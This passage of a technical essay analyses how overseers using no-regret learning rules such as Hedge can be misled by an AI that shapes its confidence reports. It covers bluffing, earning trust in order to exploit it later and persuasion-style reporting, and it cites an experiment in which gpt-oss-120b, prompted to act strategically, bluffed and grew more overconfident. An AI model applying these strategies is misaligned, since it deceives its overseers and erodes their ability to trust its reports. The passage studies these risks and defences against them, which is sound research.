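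Unequal rates can help someone adapt quickly, but they also change where the estimate settles. Suppose an overseer ignores stated confidence and keeps a single estimate $v$ of how often the AI is right. A right result raises the estimate by $\alpha(1-v)$, and a wrong one lowers it by $k\alpha v$, so failures count $k$ times as much as successes. If the AI is right a fraction $q$ of the time, the average change is zero when

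$$q(1-v)=k(1-q)\,v,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{v}{1-v}=\frac1k\cdot\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

If failures count $k$ times as much as successes, the estimated odds that the AI is right are the true odds divided by $k$. For an AI that is right 80% of the time, the true odds are 4 to 1. If failures count double, the estimated odds are 2 to 1, so the estimate settles near 67%. This is below the 70% break-even point, so the overseer refuses the AI even though its true accuracy is above that point.

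| Weight of a failure relative to a success | Estimate for an AI that is right 80% of the time | Reliability needed for the estimate to reach 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 89% | 54% |
| 1 | 80% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 73% | 78% |
| 2 | 67% | 82% |
| 3 | 57% | 88% |

Refusing work from the AI that is right 80% of the time loses an extra 0.1 per task, or 100 over 1,000 tasks, and more evidence doesn't help. An overseer who instead counts each success twice estimates 75% accuracy for an AI that is right only 60% of the time. Accepting that AI's work also loses an extra 0.1 per task.

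The estimate stays close to these values only if the learning rates are small. With rates of 0.05 after successes and 0.1 after failures, the estimate varies around 67% with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. The overseer would then accept some work after a run of successes, provided it still saw outcomes for the tasks it did by hand. Without those outcomes, the estimate would stay below 70% after first dropping below it.

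Giving failures more weight can be reasonable if errors are very harmful. An overseer that counted each failure as 7/3 of a success and accepted whenever its estimate exceeded 50% would accept exactly those AIs that are right more than 70% of the time. But an overseer that gives failures extra weight and also requires an estimate of 70% counts the harm of an error twice.

### Beliefs that don't seem to move

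*The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed data from an experiment in which 240 people used AI help with grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each of 30 tasks, participants saw whether the AI was right and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely it was to be right in future.

On average, people changed their stated beliefs about half as much as a Bayesian would have (a slope of 0.494, where 1 is a perfect match). This average combines the 67.3% of the 7,200 reports that didn't change at all with the rest, which moved about as much as the Bayesian benchmark (a slope of 0.949). The 0.949 slope doesn't show that people are nearly Bayesian when they learn, because it leaves out every case in which they didn't visibly respond.

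People can revise their trust in an AI without changing the number they report. Suppose someone estimates that an AI's advice is right 70% of the time, and gives that estimate as much weight as ten earlier tasks. One right result should raise the estimate to 73%, and one wrong result should lower it to 64%. If the person rounds to the nearest ten, they will report 70% after the right result and 60% after the wrong one. They will seem to react only to wrong results, even though they give both outcomes the same weight.

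Biswas and colleagues found that people's reported beliefs about the AI were somewhat less likely to change after it was right than after it was wrong, even allowing for the size of the surprise. They caution that coarse reporting or beliefs already near the top of the scale could explain this, so the finding is only weak evidence that people overweight failures.

Some of the missing movement seems to be a real failure to learn. Across all three tasks, the stated beliefs of participants who never changed their reports during a task differed from the AI's accuracy by an average of 29.5 percentage points at both the start and the end. Participants who changed their reports at least once reduced their average error from 30.5 points to 21.1.

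### From the laboratory to professional review

These experiments show how trust changes over a few minutes, but most are too short to show whether regret per task would approach zero. Over five tasks, even Hedge guarantees only that regret is below about 0.26 per task, which is almost as much as the loss from working by hand. This bound falls to 0.08 over 50 tasks and 0.015 over 1,500, the number of auctions in Nisan and Noti's experiment.

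A professional reviewer may see thousands of reports, which should help, but rarely learns immediately and with certainty whether each one is correct. The results from the conditions without feedback may therefore apply better to fields where errors surface late. Jones and colleagues tested only perfect feedback or none, so their results don't show how people respond to the delayed and partial evidence that reviewers usually get.

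Professionals also have stronger reasons to be careful than the participants in these experiments. Jones and colleagues paid nothing extra for correct answers, and Li and Steyvers paid one cent for each. An AI that always argues for an assigned wrong answer is also unlike most systems in use. But the chatbots in those experiments ran on GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, which are well behind current models, and a stronger model might argue for a wrong answer more convincingly.

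Expertise may help less than one would hope. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who rated themselves as more expert were no harder to persuade, though people who enjoyed effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade. But only 3% of the expertise ratings were "advanced", so the experiments are weak evidence about specialists.

Reviewers can usually investigate a claim before accepting it, which most of these participants couldn't do, but investigating doesn't always prevent mistakes. In an oversight experiment presented at the AAAI conference in January 2026, participants knew that an AI was right most of the time but not always. They became more confident in its answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. This looks like confirmation bias, the tendency to find support for what one already believes.

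A reviewer also has to know how good their own work is. The running example fixes the loss from working by hand at 0.3, but a person who overrates their own judgment will think that loss is lower and refuse too much AI work. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) cites earlier findings that seeing outcomes doesn't by itself improve people's calibration. In its own experiment, 300 novices judged whether images of blood cells showed signs of cancer. Their calibration improved only if they had practised with an AI whose probabilities were more cautious than its 94% accuracy justified. The AI's well-calibrated probabilities didn't help, apparently because they were nearly always close to 0 or 100%.

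An organisation could measure its reviewers' regret directly if it checked some of the AI answers they had rejected. Hartline notes that regret tests under partial feedback require enough exploration and known probabilities of exploring, so the organisation should choose these answers at random. Suppose a reviewer rejects the AI's answers on 400 of 1,000 tasks and does those tasks by hand, but 80% of the rejected answers were right. Rejecting them adds 40 to the reviewer's loss. Checking a random 100 of the rejected answers would estimate this added loss with a standard error of about 14.

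## Reports shaped to gain trust

So far the AI may have misjudged its work, but it hasn't chosen its words for their effect on the overseer. Now suppose that the AI, or its training, favours reports that increase the AI's future influence. This can happen even if the AI isn't scheming, because training that rewards an AI whenever someone relies on its work will favour whatever way of stating confidence makes people rely on it more.

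### Proper scoring rules

An overseer that wants honest numbers can score them with a loss that honesty minimises. Let $b$ be the AI's belief that its work is right, $r$ the confidence it states and $y$ the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). A loss $\ell(r,y)$ is a *proper scoring rule* if

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim b}\,[\ell(b,y)]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim b}\,[\ell(r,y)]\quad\text{for every } r,$$

and *strictly* proper if every dishonest statement does worse. The quadratic loss $(y-r)^2$ is strictly proper, because its expected value is

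$$b(1-r)^2+(1-b)\,r^2=(r-b)^2+b(1-b).$$

The AI's statement affects only the first term, which is zero if the AI is honest. An AI that believes 80% and states 85% adds 0.0025 to its expected loss.

Absolute loss, $|y-r|$, isn't proper. An AI that thinks an outcome is 80% likely expects to lose 0.32 by reporting 80% and only 0.2 by reporting 100%. Herrmann's suggestion to use absolute loss to weight experts is therefore risky if the experts care about their weights. *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning* (Mortazavi, Lin and Mehta, 2024) cites a 2017 result by Tim Roughgarden and Okke Schrijvers that, under mild restrictions, no randomised algorithm that weights such experts can be no-regret for absolute loss.

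### Why honesty isn't the best report under Hedge

Under a proper scoring rule, an AI minimises its expected loss by reporting honestly. But an AI that wants influence cares about trust instead, which under Hedge is an S-shaped function of the score.

Suppose the overseer uses Hedge to weigh two sources by their quadratic loss: the AI, and a fallback that always states 50% and so loses 0.25 on every task. The overseer accepts work with a stated confidence above 70% if it follows the AI, and does the task by hand if it follows the fallback. Trust is still the probability of accepting work that the AI rates above 70%, but the lead is now the fallback's total quadratic loss minus the AI's.

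When trust is near 0, the curve of trust against the lead bends upwards, so a rise in the lead adds more trust than an equal fall removes. The AI therefore gains from stating a more extreme number, which spreads out its possible scores. Near 1 the curve bends the other way, and the AI gains from stating a less extreme number.

To find the best report, let $s_1$ be the slope of the trust curve at the point the AI reaches if its work is right, and $s_0$ the slope if it is wrong. Setting the derivative of expected trust to zero gives

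$$\frac{r}{1-r}=\frac{b}{1-b}\cdot\frac{s_1}{s_0}.$$

Honesty is best only if the two slopes are equal. When trust is very low, the slope is nearly proportional to $e^{\eta L}$, where $L$ is the lead, so the ratio of slopes is $e^{\eta(2r-1)}$. When trust is very high, it is $e^{-\eta(2r-1)}$. With a learning rate of 0.5 and a belief of 80%, the two equations are

$$\frac{r}{1-r}=4e^{0.5(2r-1)}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{r}{1-r}=4e^{-0.5(2r-1)},$$

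with solutions of 85% and 76%. The table shows what an AI that believes 80% should state to maximise its expected trust on the next task.

| Trust before the report | Best report, learning rate 0.5 | Best report, learning rate 0.075 |
|---|---|---|
| almost 0 | 85.0% | 80.7% |
| 0.1 | 84.0% | 80.6% |
| 0.5 | 80.1% | 80.0% |
| 0.9 | 76.4% | 79.4% |
| almost 1 | 75.6% | 79.3% |

We calculated these figures from a special case of a condition that Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021) derive for any number of sources in *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*. The distortion is mirrored for beliefs below 50%, so a deeply distrusted AI that estimates a probability at 20% reports 15%.

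These reports are harder to correct because the direction of the misreporting changes with how much the AI is trusted. With a learning rate of 0.5, a stated 85% means 80% from a deeply distrusted AI and 89% from a deeply trusted one. A correction curve fitted to the whole record would average the two.

*No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) gives a counterexample with a different cause. The learner uses multiplicative weights, a close relative of Hedge that multiplies each weight by $1-\eta\times\text{loss}$. One source believes that an event has a 50% chance, and at least two others state 0%. If the event happens, the others lose a lot of weight, so a good score in that case gives the first source a larger share of the total weight. The first source does best by stating more than 50%. We calculate that its best report is 52.5% with three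 sources and a learning rate of 1/3.

### How large the distortion is

Under Hedge, an AI has little incentive to overstate its confidence. Stating 85% instead of 80% raises a deeply distrusted AI's expected trust by only about 0.1% of its current value, so an AI with any other reason to be honest might still report 80%. Training could still reinforce overstatement if this small advantage applied over many tasks.

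The temptation is much stronger under follow-the-leader. In an example from Frongillo and colleagues, three forecasters predict an event with a true probability of 50%. Alice states 50%, Bob 90% and Charlie 10%. Alice is by far the best forecaster, but Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it doesn't. She can win only by stating 0% or 100%, which gives her an even chance. The winner of a 2017 basketball prediction contest on the data-science site Kaggle admitted to skewing his predictions this way.

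Frongillo and colleagues prove that a low learning rate keeps the distortion small. Under Hedge with quadratic loss and $\eta<1/4$, any report more than $4\eta$ from a source's belief is worse for that source than some other report, whatever the other sources report. At a learning rate of 0.075, this bound allows a distortion of up to 30 percentage points. That is far more than the 0.7 in the table, but the bound covers cases in which the other sources' losses also depend on the outcome.

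Ordinary regret compares the overseer's loss with the loss from the best source's stated reports, so if that source distorts its reports, the benchmark gets worse too. *Belief regret* instead uses the loss the best source would have had by reporting its true beliefs. With a suitable learning rate, Frongillo and colleagues bound Hedge's belief regret by $2\sqrt{10\,T\ln K}$ for $K$ sources over $T$ tasks. For two sources and 1,000 tasks, this is 167, or 0.17 per task. The bound holds even for sources that care about their influence many tasks ahead, as long as they never choose a report when another would be better for them in every case.

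Some low-regret rules are less safe. Under the quadratic penalty, trust follows a straight line between 0 and 1, so honesty is best while trust stays between those limits. But if trust has only just fallen to 0, an error can't lower it further, so the AI does best to state 100% even if it believes 51%. If trust has only just reached 1, a good result can't raise it, so the AI does best to state 50%, which matches the fallback and can't lower trust. Frongillo and colleagues' theorem excludes this penalty because trust stops changing once it reaches 0 or 1.

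The distribution of the random noise in follow-the-perturbed-leader matters for the same reason. *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* (Sadeghi and Fazel, 2023) studies overseers that choose several sources at once. It finds that adding normally distributed noise to the scores doesn't keep sources honest, but noise from the heavier-tailed Laplace distribution keeps them approximately honest.

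### The Weighted-Score Update

Freeman and colleagues remove the incentive altogether with the *Weighted-Score Update*. If source $i$ has weight $\pi_{i,t}$ and loss $\ell_{i,t}$ on task $t$, its next weight is

$$\pi_{i,t+1}=\pi_{i,t}\Big(1-\eta\big(\ell_{i,t}-\bar\ell_t\big)\Big),\qquad \bar\ell_t=\sum_j \pi_{j,t}\,\ell_{j,t}.$$

A source gains weight if its loss is below the weighted average and loses weight if it is above.

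The rule comes from a betting scheme. Each source stakes a fraction $\eta$ of its weight on its report, and the scheme redistributes all the stakes according to the scores. The weights therefore still sum to 1, and the overseer never has to rescale them. The fraction has to be small because if sources staked everything, a good source could lose nearly all its weight on one bad prediction and take a long time to recover.

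With the AI and the fallback as the two sources, trust becomes

$$p_{t+1}=p_t+\eta\,p_t(1-p_t)\,(0.25-\ell_t),$$

where $\ell_t$ is the AI's quadratic loss. The multiplier in front of the bracket is fixed before the AI reports. Trust is therefore a straight-line function of the AI's loss, and the AI maximises its expected trust by minimising its expected loss. Since the loss is proper, it does so by being honest.

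For example, suppose trust is 0.2, the learning rate is 0.5 and the AI's belief is 80%. If the AI states 80%, trust rises by 0.0168 when the AI is right and falls by 0.0312 when it is wrong, an average gain of 0.0072. If it states 85%, trust rises by 0.0182 or falls by 0.0378, an average gain of 0.0070.

The regret proof is short. The best source's weight starts at $1/K$ and can never exceed 1, so

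$$1\;\ge\;\frac1K\prod_{t=1}^{T}\big(1-\eta(\ell_{*,t}-\bar\ell_t)\big),$$

where $\ell_{*,t}$ is that source's loss. Taking logarithms and using $\ln(1-x)\ge -x-x^2$ for $x\le\tfrac12$ gives a regret of at most $\ln K/\eta+\eta T$. At the best learning rate, $\sqrt{\ln K/T}$, the bound is

$$R_T\le 2\sqrt{T\ln K}.$$

For two sources and 1,000 tasks, the bound is 53, compared with 18.6 for Hedge. Because honesty is optimal, the bound also applies to belief regret.

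Freeman and colleagues compared the rules on forecasts from two seasons of an American football prediction contest. The Weighted-Score Update had almost the same regret as multiplicative weights, while Hedge did better than both. But every rule received the same recorded forecasts, so the comparison leaves out any benefit from more honest forecasts.

### Fewer observations and longer horizons

Honesty is harder to secure if the overseer can consult only one source per task and see only that source's loss. The overseer could estimate the missing losses as EXP3 does, but these estimates can be very large and could push a weight below zero in a linear update. Freeman and colleagues therefore have the overseer sometimes choose a source uniformly at random, which doesn't affect incentives because no source can influence that choice.

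Their regret bound becomes $2(4T)^{2/3}(K\ln K)^{1/3}$. For two sources, the bound is 0.56 per task after 1,000 tasks, which is too large to be useful, and 0.056 after a million. EXP3, which ignores incentives, has regret of order $\sqrt T$. Mortazavi and colleagues constructed sequences of losses that provably force Freeman and colleagues' algorithm to the slower $T^{2/3}$ rate. They left open whether another algorithm that gives sources an incentive to report honestly could reach $\sqrt T$.

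The Weighted-Score Update also assumes that sources care only about their weight on the next task. Trust two tasks ahead depends on $p_{t+1}(1-p_{t+1})$, which is nonlinear in $p_{t+1}$, so a source that looks further ahead can again gain by misreporting. The gain is negligible in Freeman and colleagues' examples. They proposed a lottery that keeps even these sources honest, but couldn't prove that it was no-regret.

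Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025), in *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts*, solved the problem with a similar lottery. Before each new task, the overseer does the following:

1. For every past task, pick one source at random.
2. Give that source a penalty point with probability $\tfrac12+\tfrac14\times\text{its loss on that task}$.
3. Rely on the source with the fewest points, using a small random number to break ties.

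A source's report affects only its own chance of a point on that task. That chance is linear in its loss, and fewer points are always better, so honesty is best over any number of tasks. With $T$ tasks and $K$ sources, ignoring logarithmic factors, regret grows like $\sqrt{TK}$ under full feedback and $T^{2/3}K^{1/3}$ when the overseer sees only the chosen source's report. With 100 sources, $\sqrt{TK}$ is nearly five times $\sqrt{T\ln K}$. Komiyama and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that any method that makes honesty exactly optimal must have about this much regret.

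All these results assume that the sources can't affect what they forecast, but an AI reporting on its own work can. If it does its best on a task it has an 80% chance of getting right, and honestly reports that chance, its expected quadratic loss is 0.16. If it deliberately spoils the work and reports 0%, its loss is 0. The scoring rule rewards predictable work whether or not the work is good, so the overseer also has to give the AI a reason to succeed.

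### When the number decides whether the work is accepted

The AI may also want the overseer to accept the present piece of work. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, model an AI whose payoff is

$$w_C\times\text{score}(r)+w_A\times\text{approval}(r)\times\text{reward},$$

where the score is proper, approval depends on stated confidence, and the weights $w_C$ and $w_A$ set the importance of calibration and of acting without human involvement.

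Suppose the overseer accepts work that the AI rates at 70% or above, the score is minus the quadratic loss, and approval is worth 4% of $w_C$. Stating 70% instead of a true belief $b$ lowers the expected score by $(0.7-b)^2$, so the AI states 70% for every belief between 50% and 70%. If its beliefs are spread evenly over that range, only 60% of the work it rates at 70% will be right. A separate learner for that confidence level would soon stop accepting the work, which would give the AI a reason to state 71%.

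A softer rule reduces the AI's incentive to overstate but doesn't remove it. If the overseer accepts work with probability $r$, the rating the AI reports, the AI overstates by $w_A/(2w_C)$ times the reward, or 2 percentage points here. But this overseer accepts a fifth of the work rated at 20%. In the main case Lovén and colleagues study, the overseer's best rule is a sharp threshold.

Lovén and colleagues call the result a trilemma because an AI can fully achieve any two of three aims but not all three: choosing the most useful action, stating calibrated confidence and acting without asking permission. For example, an AI that gives up usefulness can choose safe actions about which it is honestly confident. In experiments that generated several outputs and kept the one with the highest reward, they found the predicted inflation in three families of open-weight models.

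The trilemma is less serious for an overseer. Both of the proposed ways out, commitment and separating the AI's roles, preserve useful actions and calibrated reports but give up full autonomy, which an overseer that does some tasks by hand does not require.

Randomising can restore honesty in a related setting. Lovén and colleagues cite a 2014 result by Yiling Chen and colleagues, in which the decision-maker gives every option some chance of being chosen and corrects the scores as EXP3 does. This works if the AI cares only about its score, but not if it also values acceptance itself.

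### The Confidence Game

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) removes the score, so the AI is restrained only by its reputation. A user faces two tasks, one after the other, each worth 1 to her if completed. She can do a task herself, which costs 0.5 and always succeeds, or pay the AI 0.1 to attempt it. Delegating is better if the AI's chance of success is above 60%.

The AI has an 85% chance of success on an easy task and a 15% chance on a hard one. An able AI finds 80% of tasks easy, and a less able one finds 20% easy. The AI sees which kind of task it has and reports "high" or "low". An honest AI tells the truth, while a strategic one maximises its fees. The user knows neither the AI's ability nor its honesty, and sees the outcome only if she delegates. She updates by Bayes' rule and always makes the choice that looks best for the current task.

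Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting by the strategic AI cannot be an equilibrium when its reports affect its fees. On the last task, its reputation no longer matters, so it reports "high" whenever that earns a fee. If the user expected every AI to be honest on the first task, she would take "high" to mean that the task was easy and blame any failure on bad luck. A strategic AI would then report "high" on hard tasks too, because doing so wouldn't hurt its reputation.

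How often it does this depends on what would happen to its reputation and on $\delta$, the weight it puts on the first fee (the second has weight $1-\delta$). The table covers a user who delegates only after "high".

| The AI's reputation if it always says "high" | Strategic AI says "high" on hard first tasks |
|---|---|
| survives a failure | always |
| survives a success but not a failure | always if $\delta>0.46$, otherwise sometimes |
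| doesn't survive either outcome | always if $\delta>0.5$, otherwise sometimes |

The figure of 0.46 comes from comparing the first fee with the 85% chance of failing and losing the second. Below 0.46, the AI can't bluff every time, because a failure would then end its employment. It can't stop bluffing either, because the user would start to forgive failures. In one version of this equilibrium, the AI bluffs more when the user trusts it more, because she is more willing to blame a failure on bad luck.

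In equilibrium, an AI never gains by under-reporting to a user who delegates only after a "high" report, even though a "low" report prevents delegation and so hides a possible failure. Under-reporting benefits the AI only if the user considers "low" at least as good a sign as "high". That is reasonable only if fewer than half of AIs are honest and the strategic ones say "low" on easy tasks and sometimes "high" on hard ones. Such equilibria exist, but they seem unlikely in practice because they require the user to interpret reports contrary to their plain meaning.

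### How a language model played it

Arghal and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model well behind current systems, play the AI. They told it the true chance of success on each task, so any false report had to come from the incentives, not misjudgment. They asked for its first report about 4,000 times, across 100 situations that differed in the user's beliefs and the weight on the first fee.

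The model reported high confidence on 98% of the easy tasks and on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail, which is less bluffing than the theory predicts. With $\delta=0.65$, it bluffed 72% of the time in situations where the strategic AI should always bluff. It estimated a 0.68 probability that the user would accept a "high" report when she was certain to accept it, and it underestimated how much of its reputation it would keep after a failure.

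The prompt told the model that it was strategic and should maximise its payoff. The results therefore show that it would distort its reports when given that role, but they provide little evidence of how often models adopt the role unprompted. Bluffing rates also depended heavily on the prompt's wording, ranging from 56% to 86% across the versions compared.

A further test used real mathematics questions, and the model had to judge its own chances of answering correctly. It answered each question once outside the game and once inside it.

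| | Asked plainly | Inside the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 82% | 86% |
| Answers right | 73% | 67% |
| Confidence when right minus confidence when wrong | 29 points | 14 points |
| Right when stating 90% or more | 87% | 74% |

The model was already overconfident, and the game doubled the gap between its confidence and its accuracy. The problem in the third row matters more to an overseer because no correction curve can fix it. Arghal and colleagues couldn't explain why accuracy fell.

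They also calculated how much the bluffing would hurt users. A user who believed the reports would lose 68% of what she could have gained by delegating to an honest AI. 71% of that loss comes from information that the reports no longer contain, so even a user who knew exactly how the AI bluffed couldn't recover that part. For instance, when a less able AI bluffs at the measured rate, its "high" reports are right only 36% of the time. A user who knows this should never delegate to it, so she also loses the easy tasks it could have done. They assumed that a strategic AI always says "high" on the second task. The experiment didn't measure this behavior, which accounts for much of the loss.

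### Older models of reputation

Economists have long studied advisers who care about their reputation. Joel Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) shows that an adviser whose interests oppose the listener's may tell the truth for a while to build credibility. In Sobel's model, the listener learns the outcome whatever she does and is unsure only about the adviser's motives. Arghal and colleagues add uncertainty about the AI's ability, which gives a bluffing AI an excuse when it fails.

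In *Bad Reputation* (2003), Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki study a mechanic whom customers can judge only if they hire him. Dishonest mechanics always recommend an expensive repair, so an honest one who wants to look honest avoids recommending it even when the car needs it. Customers foresee this and stop hiring mechanics. A 2015 paper by Fanny Camara and Nicolas Dupuis finds that an expert paid only through reputation tends to advise inaction, because nobody then learns whether the advice was good. The AI in the Confidence Game has less reason to advise inaction because it would also lose its fee.

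### What carries over to a no-regret overseer

The users in these models reason about the adviser's motives, whereas an overseer using Hedge responds only to results. This changes the argument against honesty in the Confidence Game, which depends on a user who excuses failures. Under Hedge, each error on accepted work lowers the lead by 0.7, whether it came from a bluff or from bad luck, so a bluff on a hard task always reduces expected future trust.

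The AI also has no reason to under-report if the overseer runs a separate copy of Hedge for each report. Accepted work on an easy task raises the lead by 0.15 on average, so an AI that said "low" would give up both the acceptance and the increase in trust. An overseer that accepts some work at random keeps seeing outcomes, so it can't end up like the customers who never hire a mechanic again.

The loss of information does carry over. In the running example, an able AI from the Confidence Game says "high" on every task. It is right 71% of the time, just above the break-even point, so trust eventually approaches 1 and the overseer loses 0.29 per task. If the AI had been honest, the overseer could have accepted only the easy tasks and lost 0.18 per task. Bluffing removes 92% of the possible gain, yet an overseer that accepts everything has no regret, because neither fixed choice would have done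 better.

A less able AI can bluff much less often. If it reports "high" on more than about 7% of hard tasks, its "high" reports fall below 70% reliability and the overseer stops accepting them.

Bluffing also slows the growth of trust. With a learning rate of 0.075, trust in the able AI's "high" reports reaches 0.95 after about 260 of them if the AI is honest and about 3,900 if it always bluffs. The AI therefore has a reason to start honestly and bluff later. If its report is the same on every task, the overseer needs other information to tell hard tasks from easy ones, because reinterpreting the report won't separate them. It could use the type of task or a second opinion from a system that gains nothing if the work is accepted.

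## Earning trust in order to exploit it

An AI that looks beyond the next task can deliberately build trust and exploit it later. Suppose it gets the first 700 tasks right and the last 300 wrong. The lead climbs to 210 and then falls by 0.7 per task, so it reaches zero only after the final error. With a learning rate of 0.075, an overseer using Hedge accepts about 956 of the 1,000 pieces of work on average, including 287 of the 300 wrong ones.

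The overseer's expected loss is 300.25. Always accepting and always working by hand would each have lost 300, so its regret is only 0.25. The overseer has gained nothing from 700 correct answers, and nobody could tell from its regret that anything went wrong.

The order of the errors didn't help the AI, though. Suppose it gains 1 from every error the overseer accepts. Because the overseer has low regret against always working by hand,

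$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t(1-y_t)\;\le\;0.3\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_t+R_T.$$

The left side is the expected number of accepted errors, so it can't exceed $0.3T+R_T$. Over 1,000 tasks this bound is at most 319, however the AI times its errors. The AI could have got about 300 errors accepted openly by announcing that it would err at random on 30% of tasks. An overseer that believed this would have had no reason to refuse.

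### The commitment value

The AI's *commitment value* is the most it could gain per task by announcing a fixed policy to an overseer who then responds optimally and, by convention, breaks ties in the AI's favour. Economists call this the Stackelberg value. Here it is 0.3.

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proves that, under a mild condition on the game, a manipulator can get arbitrarily close to its commitment value against any no-regret learner. The manipulator plays its announced policy every round, adjusted slightly so that the response it wants is strictly the learner's best. The paper also proves that the manipulator can't exceed its commitment value in the long run if the learner has no swap regret.

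With two options, no regret already implies no swap regret, because replacing every use of one option is the same as always choosing the other. To bound the swap regret, let

$$A=\sum_t p_t\big[(1-y_t)-0.3\big],\qquad B=\sum_t(1-p_t)\big[0.3-(1-y_t)\big].$$

$A$ is the overseer's regret against always working by hand, and $B$ is its regret against always accepting. The overseer would have saved $A+B$ if it had worked by hand whenever it accepted and accepted whenever it worked by hand. Neither $A$ nor $B$ can exceed the bound on ordinary regret, so swap regret is at most twice that bound, or 37 over 1,000 tasks.

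The same argument applies to each report separately. If the overseer runs one copy of Hedge for "I am sure" and another for "I am not sure", each copy has low swap regret on its own tasks. An AI that changes what "I am sure" means halfway through still can't beat its commitment value by more than a vanishing amount per task. This assumes every error is equally bad for the overseer.

### How much the commitment value still allows

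A cap on the AI's gain can leave the overseer with very little. Suppose the AI is right on 35% of tasks, knows which ones, and gains 1 whenever the overseer accepts its work. It reports "this is right" on all of those tasks and on another 15% that it got wrong. It then makes the claim on 50% of tasks, and 70% of its claims are true.

| What the AI claims | Share of claims that are true | Work accepted | Overseer's loss per task |
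|---|---|---|---|
| success on the 35% it got right | 100% | 35% | 0.195 |
| success on 50%, including all the right ones | 70% | 50% | 0.30 |
| success on everything | 35% | none | 0.30 |

In the middle row, the overseer loses 0.15 per task from accepted errors and 0.15 from the half of the tasks it does by hand. It would have lost the same 0.30 by ignoring the AI. It has no regret, even when regret is measured separately for each report, because accepting the claims is as good as refusing them. Honest reports would have reduced its loss by 0.105 per task.

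Economists call this *Bayesian persuasion*, after a 2011 paper by Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow. *Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent* (Camara, Hartline and Johnsen, 2020) adapts an example from that paper. A drug company designs trials for a regulator who wants to approve only good drugs, and one drug in three is good. If the trials were fully informative, the regulator would approve a third of the drugs. The company does better with trials that recommend every good drug and half of the bad ones. A recommended drug is then as likely to be good as bad, so the regulator loses nothing by approving it, and two-thirds of the drugs reach the market.

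The overseer can improve its position by setting a stricter standard. If it rejected any kind of report that was right less than 80% of the time, the AI's best plan would be to claim success on 43.75% of tasks, and the overseer's loss would fall to 0.256. However, the AI has to believe the threat. If it didn't adapt, its reports might be right 75% of the time, and the overseer would reject them needlessly. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) proves more generally that a learner can pretend to have quite different payoffs, and so drive a manipulator away from its best commitment, while keeping its own swap regret low.

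### How close the AI gets

Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, work out how quickly the AI's gain approaches its commitment value $U^*$. Let $B$ now be the largest size of the AI's payoff, $p_0$ the probability of the rarest state (here, that the work is right) and $G$ a margin such that each of the overseer's options is best by at least $G$ under some belief. If the overseer has regret $\text{Reg}$ over $T$ tasks, counted separately for each report, the AI can guarantee an average of at least

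$$U^*-4B\sqrt{\frac{1+2/p_0}{G}}\sqrt{\frac{\text{Reg}}{T}}.$$

If the overseer has swap regret $\text{SReg}$, counted in the same way, the AI can't average more than

$$U^*+2B\,\frac{1+2/p_0}{G}\cdot\frac{\text{SReg}}{T}.$$

Both bounds hold once regret per task is small enough. The second holds even if the AI knows the overseer's algorithm and changes its reporting as it goes.

The square root in the lower bound comes from the safety margin the AI needs. At exactly 70% reliability the overseer has no reason to accept, so the AI has to claim success slightly less often. If it claims success on a share $0.5-\varepsilon$ of tasks, it loses $\varepsilon$ directly. An overseer with regret $\delta$ per task can refuse at most about $\delta/(1.4\varepsilon)$ claims per task, because each refusal now adds to its regret. The two losses balance when $\varepsilon$ is proportional to $\sqrt\delta$.

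If the AI claims success on 47% of 100,000 tasks, this calculation shows that the overseer will accept at least about 44% of its work. No reporting strategy can raise the acceptance rate above 50.4%. Lin and Chen's general constants are much looser. In this example they are 19 for the lower bound and 45 for the upper bound, while direct calculation gives about 1.7 and 1.4. But Lin and Chen also prove that the square root is unavoidable in some cases. For any strategy the AI might use, some learner with low swap regret keeps the AI's payoff that far below its commitment value.

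### A third option

When the learner has three options, no regret no longer implies no swap regret, and a manipulator can earn more than its commitment value. Hartline shows this with a game from Deng and colleagues. The leader chooses Up or Down, and the learner simultaneously chooses Left, Mid or Right. Each cell gives the leader's payoff and then the learner's, and $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number.

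| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, $\varepsilon$ | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Down | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The commitment value is 0. If the leader announces Down with probability above one half, the learner picks Mid and the leader gets −2. If the leader announces Down with probability one half or less, it gets 0 when the learner picks Left and at most 0 when the learner picks Right.

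Suppose the leader instead plays Up for 500 rounds and Down for 500, and the learner picks whichever option has the best total so far. The table uses $\varepsilon=0.1$.

| Rounds | Leader | Learner | Totals for Left, Mid, Right at the end | Leader's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Up | Left | 50, −500, 0 | 0 |
| 501–550 | Down | Left | 0, −450, 0 | 0 |
| 551–1,000 | Down | Right | −450, 0, 0 | 900 |

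From round 551 the learner should choose Mid, which would give it 1 per round. But Mid would have lost 500 over the first half, and its total doesn't return to zero until the end of the second half. The leader averages 0.9 per round, and this average approaches 1 as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

Hedge moves between options gradually, so the leader gains a little less. We calculate that the leader averages 0.79 over 10,000 rounds with the learning rate that minimises the regret bound. The average approaches 0.9 as the game gets longer.

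The learner ends with a total of 0, and it has no regret because always choosing Mid or always choosing Right would also have given it 0. *Mean-based algorithms* (2026) makes this point about the same game and calls such learners predictable rather than exploitable. The learner would also have got 0 if the leader had announced its best policy, so the leader's extra gain didn't come out of the learner's payoff. But the learner could have earned 450 by choosing Mid whenever it chose Right.

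### Steering a learner by its totals

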